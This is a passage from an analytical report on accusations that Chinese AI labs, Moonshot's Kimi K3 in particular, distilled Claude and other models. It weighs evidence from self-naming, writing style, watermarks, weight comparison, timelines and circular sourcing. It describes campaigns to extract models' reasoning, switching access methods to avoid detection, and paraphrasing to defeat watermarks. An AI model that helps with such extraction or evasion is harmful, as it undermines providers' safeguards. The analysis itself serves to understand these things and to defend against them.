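The consistency of the wrong name also matters. A model called Perceptron Mk1 misnamed itself 88% of the time but used more than a dozen different identities, which suggests that it never learned a stable name. When Kimi K2 and K2.5 gave a wrong name, it was Claude 95 to 100% of the time, which suggests that their training data contained a lot of Claude's text. But some versions of OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, call themselves ChatGPT just as consistently. The institute publishes its training data, which includes the ChatGPT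 conversations in WildChat, so that result did not require false accounts.

Web text could explain why K3 calls itself Claude rather than ChatGPT, the more famous product. Berczi and Kim point out that developers of open-weight models have long trained them not to call themselves ChatGPT, because the mistake was so common. A model that has learned to avoid "ChatGPT" may fall back on "Claude". Greenblatt's data fit this, since K3's reasoning traces mentioned OpenAI three times as often as Anthropic as a creator it should avoid naming.

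Claude models make the same kind of mistake. In the 190-model survey, one introduced itself as Qwen in Chinese and one called itself DeepSeek-V3 in Russian. In June 2026 Kilo, a company that makes coding tools, collected reports that Claude Opus 4.8 called itself Qwen when questioned in Chinese. One user of V2EX, a Chinese programmers' forum, had assumed that fake resellers were responsible, but then got the same answer from the official API. The survey also suggests that resellers are not the cause, since Opus 4.8 gave wrong names at about the same rate through Anthropic's own API, a routing service and Amazon.

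Kilo doubted that Anthropic had distilled Qwen, arguing that a real trace of distillation would probably appear every time, whereas Opus often gave its correct name. The same argument would count against distillation in K3, which called itself Kimi in six answers out of ten. A better reason to doubt that Anthropic distilled Qwen is that Opus 4.8 misidentified itself only in Chinese, where much of the chatbot text online comes from Chinese models. The Kimi models misidentified themselves in English, where ChatGPT's output is widespread and Claude's isn't obviously more common. Web text is therefore a somewhat weaker explanation for Kimi than for Claude, but still a possible one.

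A model's correct use of its own name is also weak evidence about its training. ZenMux's *Data Explorer*, which tracks how models identify themselves, lists both Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro as correct in every language it tested. A lab that trains on Claude's answers can use a few lines of code to replace "Claude" with its own model's name.

UDN's *Kimi K3遭控蒸餾Claude 月之暗面：性能源自三大自研技術* reports that Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's business side, denied the charge on 21 July. He said that K3's gains came from original architecture and not from distilling existing models. That could be accurate even if the training data contained a good deal of Claude's text, because his statement is about where K3's performance came from. Self-naming cannot show how such text got there, since Moonshot's staff might have collected it, a data vendor might have sold it to them, or it might have been on the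 open web.

### Similar style and similar answers

DeepSeek's R1 came under the same suspicion early in 2025, and one widely reported test compared its writing style with that of other models. Copyleaks, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, trained three classifiers on text from Claude, Gemini, Llama and OpenAI's models, and assigned a text to one of these four families only if all three classifiers agreed. In March 2025 it reported that this method had assigned 74.2% of R1's texts to OpenAI's models.

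The classifiers were almost never wrong about texts from the four families, but that accuracy doesn't carry over to R1, because DeepSeek was not one of the options. The classifiers could only name one of the four families or disagree, so they attributed any text that happened to read like ChatGPT to OpenAI. They disagreed about nearly all the texts from Microsoft's Phi-4, so they didn't attribute every unfamiliar model to OpenAI. But Microsoft's technical report on Phi-4 describes GPT-4 as its teacher, so the test missed a case in which the developer had openly said that it trained on an OpenAI model's output.

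Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) found in *Every Model Leaves a Trace* that model-specific traces remain detectable in distilled models, and even in light adaptations of one base model. Attribution became less reliable as they altered vocabulary and surface features, though a substantial signal remained. A lab could deliberately make such changes by having its own model rewrite the teacher's answers before training.

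Berczi and Kim counted how often a few habits of phrasing appeared in answers to questions that tempted the model to lie. The table gives the percentage of answers with each habit. The last column is for Zhipu's GLM 5.2 with a one-line instruction saying that it was Claude.

| Habit | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM 5.2 | GLM 5.2 as "Claude" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening such as "I want to be direct with you" | 88 | 0 | 11 | 12 | 42 |
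| "genuinely" | 92 | 37 | 56 | 28 | 69 |
| "I appreciate" | 1 | 0 | 21 | 11 | 61 |
| Em dash | 0 | 92 | 95 | 54 | 93 |

K3 uses Claude's most distinctive opening about an eighth as often as Claude does, and its punctuation matches GPT-5.2's. Greenblatt found that K3 talked about its values much as Claude does, but that its reasoning traces read more like those of OpenAI's models. The comparison of habits is described as exploratory and uses hand-picked habits, so it cannot clear K3. But it makes it hard to argue from style that K3 is a copy of Claude.

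GLM's last column is weaker evidence against it than it looks, because its imitation of Claude doesn't match the real model. GLM uses "I appreciate" in 61% of answers when imitating Claude, while Claude uses it in 1%. GLM seems to have learned a caricature of Claude, which could have come from other people's descriptions and parodies as easily as from Claude's own answers.

The same one-line instruction also changed how GLM handled politically sensitive questions about China. It gave uncensored answers 17% of the time by default and 85% when told it was Claude. Telling GLM that another Western lab had made it raised the figure to between 62 and 81%, so most of the change came from the supposed country of origin rather than a hidden Claude character. K3's behaviour hardly changed when the researchers told it that it was Claude.

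Small habits that nobody designed might be harder to explain away. Language models usually have favourites when asked for a random number from 1 to 100, and a student might inherit its teacher's. Tosea's *Kimi K2.5 Behavioral Fingerprint* (2026) records that K2.5 chose 47 in 11 of 26 attempts and named teal as its favourite colour in 8 of 26. Tosea's *Kimi K2.6 Behavioral Fingerprint* (2026) records that its successor preferred 37 and magenta. If these habits change between two consecutive models from one lab, a mismatch between a student and its supposed teacher is very weak evidence that the student did not learn from it. Both Kimi models also called a coin flip heads more than 90% of the time, but that would count as evidence only if most other models did not do the same.

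Shared oddities are better evidence than shared good answers, because models trained separately are less likely to have the same oddities. Mowshowitz quotes an example in which K3, like Claude, gave a lower probability of the AI bubble bursting when the question concerned investing in Anthropic. If other models do not do this, K3 probably learned it from text written by or about Claude.

If R1 writes like ChatGPT, the similarity alone does not show which model learned from the other; that takes dates or other evidence. Both may also have learned from a third source, such as the same public dataset or data vendor.

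The teacher may also be a model that anyone is free to copy, such as GPT-oss-20b, which the American agencies list among the models Moonshot distilled. Its full reasoning is visible, so K3's OpenAI-like traces could have come from it without any request to OpenAI's servers.

### Marks planted in the answers

A provider can deliberately plant a trace in its model's text, called a text watermark, rather than look for accidental ones. Before the model writes each token, the provider's software uses a secret key and the preceding few tokens to split the vocabulary at random into two halves, one of which is labelled "green". It then slightly raises the probability of every green token. Readers don't notice the change, but over a long text more than half of the tokens are green, and anyone with the key can count them.

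A student model trained on watermarked answers picks up some of the watermark's preference for certain words. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Tom Sander and colleagues at Meta trained small models on watermarked text and tested what those models wrote. They could detect the watermark with a p-value below 0.00001 even when only 5% of the training text carried it. The p-value is the chance of getting a result at least that strong from a model that had never seen watermarked text.

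Suppose a provider suspects model M and collects 10,000 tokens of its writing. An innocent model should produce about 5,000 green tokens. M produces 5,200 green and 4,800 others. The test statistic is

z = (G − T/2) / (√T / 2)

where G is the number of green tokens and T the total. Here z = 200 / 50 = 4, and the p-value is about 0.00003, or 1 in 32,000. The excess is only two percentage points, so the result depends on how much text the provider collects.

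| Green tokens | Other tokens | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 520 | 480 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| 5,200 | 4,800 | 4 | 0.00003 |
| 20,800 | 19,200 | 8 | less than 0.000000000000001 |

In all three rows 52% of the tokens are green. The calculation assumes that each token is an independent trial. This assumption fails if M repeats phrases, so a careful tester counts each distinct sequence once. The p-value is not the probability that the lab is innocent, which also depends on the other evidence, as with the clues about identity in the previous section.

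The preference in Sander's students was a side effect of training, and some of it would fade if marked text were a tiny part of a very large training set. In *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026) designed a mark to survive. Their method uses a stand-in for the unknown student to choose the tokens that would leave the strongest mark after training. In tests on school mathematics, dialogue and programming, it gave stronger detection than earlier marks with minimal loss of quality, even when the researchers did not know the student's design. However, the researchers trained the students themselves, and a lab that suspected a mark could paraphrase the answers before training or mix them with text from several other models.

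A provider has to mark its answers before they are copied, so it cannot use marks to investigate unmarked answers it has already sold. M will also carry the mark if its developer trains on marked answers that a customer posted on a forum. To find out which accounts' answers ended up in M, a provider could give each account its own key and test M for every key. But with 25,000 accounts, roughly the number in Anthropic's June letter about Alibaba, a false-match rate of 1 in 32,000 for each key would produce about 0.8 false matches on average. The provider would need a much stricter threshold, and therefore more text from M. Even a correct match would identify only the account, which might belong to a reseller rather than to M's developer.

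Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek used Claude for grading, among other things, and these tests can detect almost none of that use. A student model trained on scores is not trained on the teacher's text, so it cannot pick up a preference for the words the teacher's watermark favours. It might absorb some of Claude's preferences among answers, but nobody has a reliable way to measure that.

Because the watermark key is secret, only the provider can run the test. Outsiders again have to trust the provider, which removes much of the appeal of model-side evidence. If the provider published the key, other labs could check the result, but they could also filter marked text out of their training data. The provider could instead give the key to a neutral examiner. No accuser appears to have published any watermark result against a named model.

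### Descent from published weights

A lab can also alter a model whose weights are public and release it as its own work. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this from distillation. The lab starts with the original weights and may fine-tune them, remove some, store them at lower precision or merge them with another model's.

A tester can usually detect the first kind of copying by comparing the two models' weights. Training starts from random numbers, so the weights of separately trained models don't line up. The similarity score (1 for identical, 0 for unrelated) between blocks of 1,000,000 weights from each will typically be within about 0.002 of zero. A fine-tuned copy might score 0.99, because fine-tuning changes each weight only slightly. Even a score of 0.1 would be far too high to be chance. A copier can hide the match by reordering the model's internal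 units, which leaves its behaviour unchanged, so the tester has to undo any reordering first.

Cruder comparisons have led to disputed accusations. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI accused Huawei of deriving its Pangu Pro model from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The two models had different designs, so the group compared how widely the weights were spread in each layer, and reported a correlation of 0.927. Huawei denied building on another company's model, and critics said the method also gave high scores to models with no known connection. The comparison reduced billions of weights to a few dozen numbers, which may follow a similar curve from the first layer to the last in any large language model.

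Owners of open models can also plant a watermark in the weights, much as providers can in their answers. *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers* (2026) describes a method that trains a watermark into a model's answers in one chosen area, such as French. The owner can then ask a suspected copy questions in French and look for the watermark in its answers. Strong watermarks make the model's French worse for honest users, so the method changes a token only where the model was nearly undecided. Swapping "grand" for "vaste" does little harm when the model gives them almost equal probability, whereas replacing "Paris" in a sentence about the French capital would spoil the answer. This makes the signal in each answer fainter, but the owner can combine the signals from many answers.

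None of this can settle the accusations about Claude, because there is no reason to expect a distilled student's weights to resemble its teacher's. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open model, so it cannot simply be one of them renamed. A clean lineage test would show that Moonshot did not relabel somebody else's model, but it would not be evidence for or against claim 5.

Published weights allow one other test, which also requires the provider's logs. Training on an answer raises the probability that a model assigns to it. Anthropic, or an examiner with access to its logs, could therefore compare the probability that K3 assigns to the answers Moonshot allegedly collected with the probability it assigns to unreleased Claude answers to similar questions. If K3 consistently assigned higher probabilities to the delivered answers, they were very probably in its training data.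 Ordinary web text could not explain the difference unless the customers had also posted the answers online.

The effect on any one answer would be small, and researchers have found such tests unreliable for individual texts in very large training sets, though having millions of exchanges to test would help. A positive result would not show whether Moonshot made the requests or bought the answers from somebody who did. No accuser appears to have published such a test.

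## Whether copied answers explain a rival model: the Kimi K3 dispute

The dispute over K3 is about whether Moonshot trained the model on a rival's answers (claim 5) and how much of K3's ability came from those answers (claim 6). Nobody has published a test of K3's weights against Anthropic's logs, so the argument has relied on dates, the model's design and information that the US government has not released.

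### From the release to the accusation

Moonshot released K3 on 16 July 2026. Soon afterwards, the company Arena reported that developers preferred K3's front-end code (the part of a website or app that users see) to that of every leading American model, including Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Arena has people compare models' work without knowing which model produced it.

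In *What the New Kimi K3 Model Really Means*, Coutures, Drew and Holmes interviewed Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, who thought K3 challenged the idea that Chinese labs advance simply by distilling. K3's Arena ranking is weak evidence for his view, since a distilled model can also write good front-end code. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thought headlines overstated what the Arena result showed and estimated that K3 was about six months behind the best closed models.

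Suspicion of distillation began with the screenshots in which K3 called itself Claude. On 21 July Moonshot's head of business denied that K3's gains came from distilling other models. This was a response to online speculation, since Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, did not make the official accusation until the next day.

Kratsios wrote on X that the government had information that Moonshot had developed K3 by distilling Fable 5. According to Deutsche Welle, he also alleged that Moonshot had built an elaborate internal system that distilled American models and switched between access methods to avoid detection. He added that the company had bought servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had probably used them in Thailand. He published no evidence. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, repeated the charge and called the episode a "heist".

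### What the timeline allows

Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, made the best-known objection on 23 July. Xian noted that Fable had gone public on 1 July and joked that training a new frontier model in 15 days deserved a world record (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Researchers including Elie Bakouch and Nathan Lambert also doubted the timeline.

Moonshot itself used a longer figure. According to ignacyr's personal blog post *being second best in the agi race just got way cheaper*, the company argued that the 37 days between the releases of Fable 5 and K3 were too few to train a leading model. Counting back 37 days from 16 July gives 9 June.

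The two figures differ because Fable 5 went on sale twice. Lawfare reported that the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and that the models returned on 1 July. Before K3 came out, customers could therefore use Fable 5 for about three days in June and 15 in July.

Whether that was enough time depends on how Moonshot allegedly used the answers. Labs train large models in stages, and they can use another model's answers in several of them.

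| Stage | What the lab does | Room for Fable 5's answers in K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Trains the model to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text | Almost none |
| Mid-training | Continues with selected material, such as reasoning traces | Some, if this stage ran into June |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Trains the model on example answers | Some, in June or in a short extra round in July |
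| Reinforcement learning | Has the model attempt tasks and favours the attempts that score well | Some, if Fable graded attempts or wrote tasks |

The model card Moonshot released with K3's weights gives no date for the end of pretraining. However, K3's training data reportedly stops in early 2026, and the stages after pretraining take weeks or months, so pretraining had very probably finished before 9 June.

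Third-party notes on Moonshot's technical report, published on the model-sharing site Hugging Face as *Kimi K3*, describe the later stages of training. Moonshot first fine-tuned the model on example answers. It then used reinforcement learning to train nine specialised versions, which differed in subject and in how long they reasoned, and finally trained a single model to combine what the nine had learned.

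The last step is also a form of distillation, but the teachers were Moonshot's own models. Fable could hardly have been another teacher, because the method normally needs the teacher's token probabilities, which Claude's customers do not see. Any Fable answers used as examples would normally have come before the reinforcement learning, which leaves little time for Moonshot to have used them.

Collecting the answers would have been the easier part. Anthropic attributed more than 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot, an average of about 250,000 a day. At that rate, Moonshot could have collected 750,000 exchanges in the three June days and 4.5 million over all 18 days. An AI agent may need 50 exchanges to complete one programming task, so 4.5 million exchanges might cover 90,000 completed tasks.

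Chinese labs also tend to release models soon after training them. In *Open models recap*, a July podcast with Florian Brand of the AI company Prime Intellect, Lambert recalled that they used to publish weights within hours or days, or perhaps a week, of finishing reinforcement learning. K3's training may therefore have continued into July. Moonshot could have gathered Fable's answers from 9 to 12 June, fine-tuned on them that month and finished in early July. It could also have added a brief round of fine-tuning just before release.

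The timeline therefore rules out K3 having been built on Fable 5 from the start, and it makes a large contribution from Fable 5 unlikely. Claim 5 could still be true of Fable 5, but only on a modest scale.

The 15 days have no bearing on Anthropic's older Opus models, which customers could use throughout K3's development. Anthropic had attributed 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot by February. If Kratsios had named Claude in general, the 15 days would have been irrelevant.

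### Moonshot's explanation

Moonshot AI attributes K3's performance mainly to its design. The model card, *Kimi K3*, describes three changes. The first reduces the computation needed for attention, the operation that lets a model use earlier tokens to produce the next one; 69 of K3's 93 layers use this method. The second lets layers draw more selectively on the results of earlier layers. The third divides much of the network into 896 groups of weights, called experts, and uses only 16 of them for each token. As a result, only 104 billion of K3's 2.8 trillion parameters are active at a time.

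Moonshot estimates that these changes made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as K2, released a year earlier. This means that K3 should perform roughly as well as the K2 design would have with 2.5 times as much computing power. Outsiders can check the design because Moonshot has published the weights, but the 2.5 figure is the company's own measurement.

A better design would explain why K3 learned more from its data, but not where the data came from. In its announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, Moonshot credited the gain to the new design "together with refined training and data recipes". A data recipe could mean anything from better filtering of web pages to a collection of Claude's reasoning traces. Moonshot did not release the training data, according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*.

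Size and computing power also help explain K3's quality. According to Neurohive, developers of other open models had kept them near 1 trillion parameters while working on reinforcement learning, whereas Moonshot expanded both. Lambert believes that Chinese labs had far more computing power for this generation of models than for the last, partly through smuggled chips and data centres abroad. Brand added that they have few paying customers to serve, which leaves more computing power for training. If Kratsios's own accusation about the GB300 servers is correct, those servers are a reason for K3's quality other than distillation.

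Moonshot changed the size, the design, the data and probably the computing power between generations, so comparing K3 with an earlier Kimi model cannot isolate the effect of any one change.

Mowshowitz made a rough comparison between K3 and earlier Chinese models, using an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. In an unofficial early result, K3 fell exactly on the earlier models' trend line, and he doubted that it was much different from what one would expect of a Kimi model with 2.8 trillion parameters. A sudden gain from Fable should have put K3 above the line. But if the earlier Chinese models also learned from Claude, the trend already includes the benefit of distillation, and K3 could have had the same help.

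Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, did not think distillation could explain K3's performance. His view carries some weight because OpenAI is one of the accusers, but he was speaking personally and had made fairly limited use of the model.

K3's uneven scores suggest where copied answers might have helped. The table shows two benchmarks from the model card, which compares K3 with other models. Terminal-Bench tests models on command-line tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam consists of difficult academic questions.

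| Benchmark | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3 | 88.0 | 84.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 43.5 | 53.3 | 49.8 |

K3 matches Fable on the practical skill but trails both Claude models on broad knowledge, which comes mostly from pretraining. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated that the quality of K3's pretraining is about eight months behind the leaders. Mowshowitz thinks its later training is closer to theirs, in part because of distillation. He considers distillation from Claude clearly part of the story but "nothing close to the whole story". The uneven scores fit that view, but they would also fit a lab that spent most of its reinforcement learning on programming, as many labs do.

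Some people took K3's apparent weakness at hacking as further evidence that it had learned from Fable. A tester who posts as s1r1us found K3 worse than Grok 4.5 on most of a private set of security benchmarks. Fable's safeguards refuse many hacking tasks, so a model trained on its answers might not have learned to do them. But other open models have the same weakness, and a lab can also cause it by leaving hacking out of the training data. K3 matched GPT-5.5 on a different private benchmark, so it is not clear that K3 is weak at hacking.

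### Fable or Opus

Moonshot did use Fable 5, according to its own model card. According to the notes under the benchmark table, Moonshot took some of Fable's scores from public leaderboards and obtained others itself. It ran Fable 5 through Claude Code on several benchmarks, including an in-house test of 80 programming tasks. On that test, Anthropic's safeguards led to one refusal and 13 "fallbacks", which appear to be cases where a weaker Claude model takes over.

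Anthropic does not serve companies in China, so this use very probably broke its regional rule (claim 1). The use is poor evidence for claim 5, because comparing a new model with a competitor's takes a tiny fraction of the requests that distillation needs. The card does not explain how Moonshot got access.

The evidence about training is contradictory. The NSA, CISA and FBI wrote in an advisory on 8 September that Moonshot had taken significant amounts of data from Fable 5 for K3. Anthropic's threat report, published two days later, states in its introduction that only one of the misuse cases, a distillation case, involved Fable or the more restricted Mythos models. That case seems to be Zhipu's, since Zhipu, which wanted Fable's hacking skills, is the only lab the report describes as targeting that model.

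Anthropic tied Moonshot mainly to Opus. It described the year's distillation campaigns collectively as targeting "Opus-class models", and the great majority of the customer requests it caught Moonshot relaying to Claude went to Opus. Its count for Moonshot covers May to July, which includes every day Fable was on sale before K3's release.

Several explanations would reconcile the two accounts, and the published evidence does not favour any of them.

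- Moonshot may have reached Fable through one of the cloud companies that sell Claude. The government could have learned of the traffic from that company's customer records, while Anthropic's count left it out.
- Moonshot may have bought transcripts. Anthropic wrote that the company also worked on reasoning traces "harvested through other means". If a reseller's customers had used Fable and the reseller sold its logs, Anthropic would have seen only the reseller's accounts.
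- The government may have separate intelligence, such as an intercepted message or a source inside the company, about data that Anthropic never saw leave.
- Anthropic may have filed some requests for Fable under Opus, if Opus was the model that took over when the safeguards stepped in.
- Anthropic may have left a case out. It described its report as a selection of notable cases, so the statement about Fable covers only those it included.

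One of the two documents may also be wrong. The agencies' advisory has other problems with dates and model names, and Anthropic may have worded its introduction loosely. The institutions had different interests. The White House had already committed itself to the Fable version in July. Anthropic had reason to present Fable's new defences as effective, but also to want the government to take distillation seriously.

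If Moonshot learned mostly from Opus, the 15-day objection fails, but Kratsios's accusation was wrong about the source. If it learned from Fable, he was right about the source, but the short timeline limits how much of K3's ability he can attribute to Fable.

### How much distillation adds

Experiments on small models have found large gains from distillation. DeepSeek reported one such experiment in its January 2025 paper on R1. Its researchers trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning alone and another on answers from R1. On the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, the first copy scored 47.0% and the second 72.6%. On a test of programming problems, the scores were 40.2% and 57.2%.

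At about the same time, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues at Stanford and other institutions showed that a student can gain from very little data. They trained another Qwen model of the same size on 1,000 reasoning traces from Google's Gemini. The number of AIME problems it solved, out of 30, rose from 8 to 15, or to 17 when the researchers also made it reason for longer.

These students had a lot to gain because neither had much training in long reasoning. K3 has almost 90 times as many parameters, and Moonshot had already trained earlier Kimi models to reason. DeepSeek's researchers called distillation economical and effective but thought that progress beyond the best existing models might need stronger pretraining and more reinforcement learning.

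Anthropic claims that the effect is still large. It wrote in September that, in its own research, distillation gave "significant uplift" in programming, reasoning and tool use, with fewer exchanges than the accused labs had harvested. The company did not describe the student model, the size of the gain or the number of exchanges. The harvests in the report range from 400,000 exchanges for Xiaomi to 151 million for Alibaba, so "fewer" could mean under 400,000 or tens of millions. The 2025 experiments make the claim plausible for a weak student model, but they offer little help in judging it for a lab that already trains models close to the leading ones.

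A lab that cannot use Claude can still distil a free model, so Claude gives it only the extra benefit over that model. Brand asked how much more a lab would get from 10 million tokens of the latest Claude model's output than from the same amount written by an open model two generations older. He doubted anyone would publish the answer, since a paper would have to reveal how its authors had extracted Claude's reasoning.

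Lambert thinks the difference may be small. Researchers who have tried using the strongest available model as a teacher have not found it to be the best one, and Lambert noted that a leading open dataset for this kind of training still came from QwQ-32B, a Qwen model from early 2025. Lambert was also not sure that reasoning traces from Claude would make an open model such as OLMo smarter. If this holds for students as large as K3, the accused labs went to considerable trouble to get data that they could have replaced. Their effort suggests that they disagree, although Mowshowitz points out that copying Claude may be worth the effort even if it helps only a little.

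The technology writer Ben Thompson argued in July that distillation matters more as labs rely on reinforcement learning, because a strong model can grade the student's attempts. Lambert disagreed. He replied that a large run includes tens of millions of attempts, so having Fable or GPT-5.6 grade them would be extremely expensive and slow, and a lab's own small grading model might do just as well.

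The cost of grading depends on where the lab buys its tokens. If a run has 30 million attempts and the grader reads 50,000 tokens for each, grading would cost $7.5 million at an assumed $5 per million tokens. At a transfer station's usual price of one yuan for a dollar's worth of tokens, it would cost about $1 million. A large lab could afford either amount. Volume is a bigger obstacle, because the 23 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot would not cover 30 million gradings, even if Moonshot had used Claude for nothing else.

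A lab can use a strong teacher model in reinforcement learning much more cheaply by having it write the tasks. If Claude wrote 100,000 programming tasks, each with a program to check the result, and the student attempted each task 300 times, that would also make 30 million attempts but need only a few hundred thousand requests to Claude. Lambert considers writing hard problems with reliable checks one of the main difficulties in training leading models. Anthropic alleges that Zhipu had Claude write tasks, solutions and tests, and that Alibaba used it to help build its training environments. Thompson may therefore be right that distillation helps with reinforcement learning, though for a different reason.

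Lambert and Brand agreed that distillation helps Chinese labs, but less than many people assume. They also pointed out that anyone can access K3's output, including its reasoning. If distillation were enough to produce a model like K3, other labs could soon match it by training on its answers.

### The delay to GLM-5.5

If distilled data is important, labs' progress should slow when it becomes harder to get. Reuters reported signs of this in late November 2026, in an article The Business Times published as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but had not done so. One of them said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation had partly caused the delay.

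The evidence for that cause is one anonymous person's judgement, and "partly" means there may be other causes. GLM-5.5 will have about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the 750-billion-parameter model Zhipu had been building on. Labs are often late with the first model of a new size.

Limited computing power is the other likely cause. A US rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres abroad. The same person told Reuters that the rule could push GLM-5.5 into the first quarter of 2027 or later. But the rule can hardly explain why Zhipu missed its November date, because operators that already provided such access may continue without a licence until 17 February 2027, according to VOA, the American state broadcaster. Some companies may have pulled back early, since Moonshot reportedly abandoned a $150 million deal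 for Nvidia chips in Indonesia. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows China's technology industry, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on foreign data centres than other Chinese developers do, and that Zhipu has been working with Huawei's chips. Huawei's chips are also in short supply for training.

Kyle Chan, who studies China at the Brookings Institution, told VOA that safeguards against distillation and limits on computing power should affect different products. The safeguards limit the data for later training, so they should first slow updates to existing models. Limits on computing power should slow the large pretraining runs behind new flagships. Zhipu's releases in November followed the second pattern. GLM-5.4, built on its existing model, came out that month, while the new flagship, GLM-5.5, was late. This suggests that limited computing power or the difficulty of the larger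 model contributed more to the delay than the safeguards did, though Zhipu may also have needed distilled data to finish GLM-5.5's later training.

Another person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the safeguards had slowed Moonshot as well, and that it had begun to distil models from Google and Meta instead because getting data from Anthropic and OpenAI had become so difficult. If this is true, Moonshot expects enough benefit from distillation to rebuild its methods around new teacher models. But if Lambert is right that the strongest model is not always the best teacher, Moonshot may lose little by switching, and the delay may last only as long as the rebuilding takes.

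## Who else confirms the accusations, and how independent they are

Outsiders cannot inspect Anthropic's logs, so many readers judge its accusations by how many others have made the same ones. By December 2026 these included OpenAI, the White House, three federal agencies, a committee of Congress and several think tanks. Their agreement supports the accusations only where they looked at different evidence.

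A second source corroborates an accusation only if it does not depend on the first source's data. Circular reporting happens when several sources repeat one set of data and people count them as separate. Suppose a company tells a ministry that Lab X ran 5,000 accounts. A minister repeats this in a speech, two newspapers report the speech, and a think tank cites the newspapers. A reader finds five sources, but only the company has seen the accounts, so the other four would repeat any mistake it made.

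### How one claim comes to look like several

In 2025, the House Select Committee on China concluded that it was "highly likely" that DeepSeek used unlawful distillation to build R1. In April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood, who directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, told the committee that "independent reporting" had corroborated this. *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026) cites two press articles from 29 January 2025 as evidence. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was investigating DeepSeek, and Fortune reported that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had accused DeepSeek. The independent reporting therefore consisted of the alleged victim's suspicion and an official's statement. Sacks may have had his own information, or he may have been repeating what OpenAI had told the government.

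Mahmood also noted that DeepSeek's V3 often called itself ChatGPT, which anyone could check. This is a second source that doesn't depend on OpenAI's logs, but it is weak evidence because a model can learn to do this from ordinary web text.

Claims also tend to harden as people repeat them. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*, which reprints a Bloomberg article, OpenAI and Microsoft began by investigating whether DeepSeek had obtained data without authorisation. A year later, in FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), both companies had "claimed" that DeepSeek partly trained R1 on ChatGPT. (FDD is the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute.)

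Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published on 12 February 2026, describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning. The prompts told the model to reason in the user's own language. Google inferred from the breadth of the questions that somebody wanted to copy Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. It said its systems had recognised the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning traces.

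Google did not name a lab or a country for this campaign. It attributed extraction attempts in general to researchers and private companies "globally", and wrote that they can use legitimate API access. The campaign targeted non-English reasoning, which would be as useful to a developer in Seoul or Paris as to one in Beijing. Yet Mahmood cited this report as evidence that Google had accused Chinese companies. Wildeford, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, likewise wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had each published evidence of campaigns by Chinese AI companies. Google's report confirms that a third large provider sees bulk attempts to extract reasoning, but it does not support the accusations against any particular lab.

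### What OpenAI saw for itself

OpenAI is in a much better position to corroborate Anthropic, because it has its own customers and logs. It sent its memo to the House committee on 12 February 2026, 11 days before Anthropic's first public accusation. OpenAI wrote that it had "observed accounts associated with DeepSeek employees" developing ways around its access restrictions, and that it knew DeepSeek employees had "developed code to access U.S. AI models and obtain outputs for distillation" (quoted in Seetharaman and Arámburo, 2026, *OpenAI says China's DeepSeek trained its AI by distilling US models*).

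OpenAI could have learned about the accounts from its logs. It is less clear how it learned about the code, which would normally sit on DeepSeek's computers, and the sentence refers to American models in general. DeepSeek employees may have asked ChatGPT to help write or repair the code. If so, OpenAI had unusually good evidence of who was asking and why, since it is hard to think of another use for a program that collects a model's answers for distillation. But the quoted passages do not explain how OpenAI knew, and the company declined to comment on the memo when Bloomberg asked.

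Anthropic then traced accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers through its own request metadata. Two companies with separate logs had therefore linked bulk querying to the same lab's staff, which is the best corroboration of claim 3 (that the lab's people ran a campaign) in any of these cases. American labs share leads, so one company may have started from the other's, but this would weaken the corroboration only slightly if each then found DeepSeek's staff in its own records. The memo, as quoted, also gives no volume, so it could describe a large programme or a handful of engineers.

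Mahmood quotes other parts of the memo, in which OpenAI wrote that it had seen behaviour consistent with distillation from "several major Chinese LLM providers" and some university labs. OpenAI also reported attacks originating in Russia and said that distillers now use its models to filter data and in place of human graders. Anthropic later described similar uses of Claude.

OpenAI was more cautious about Moonshot AI at first. On 22 July, the day Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5, Bloomberg asked OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, about Kimi K3. He said it was "still too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models, according to Herald Business' *OpenAI president says it's too early to judge*.

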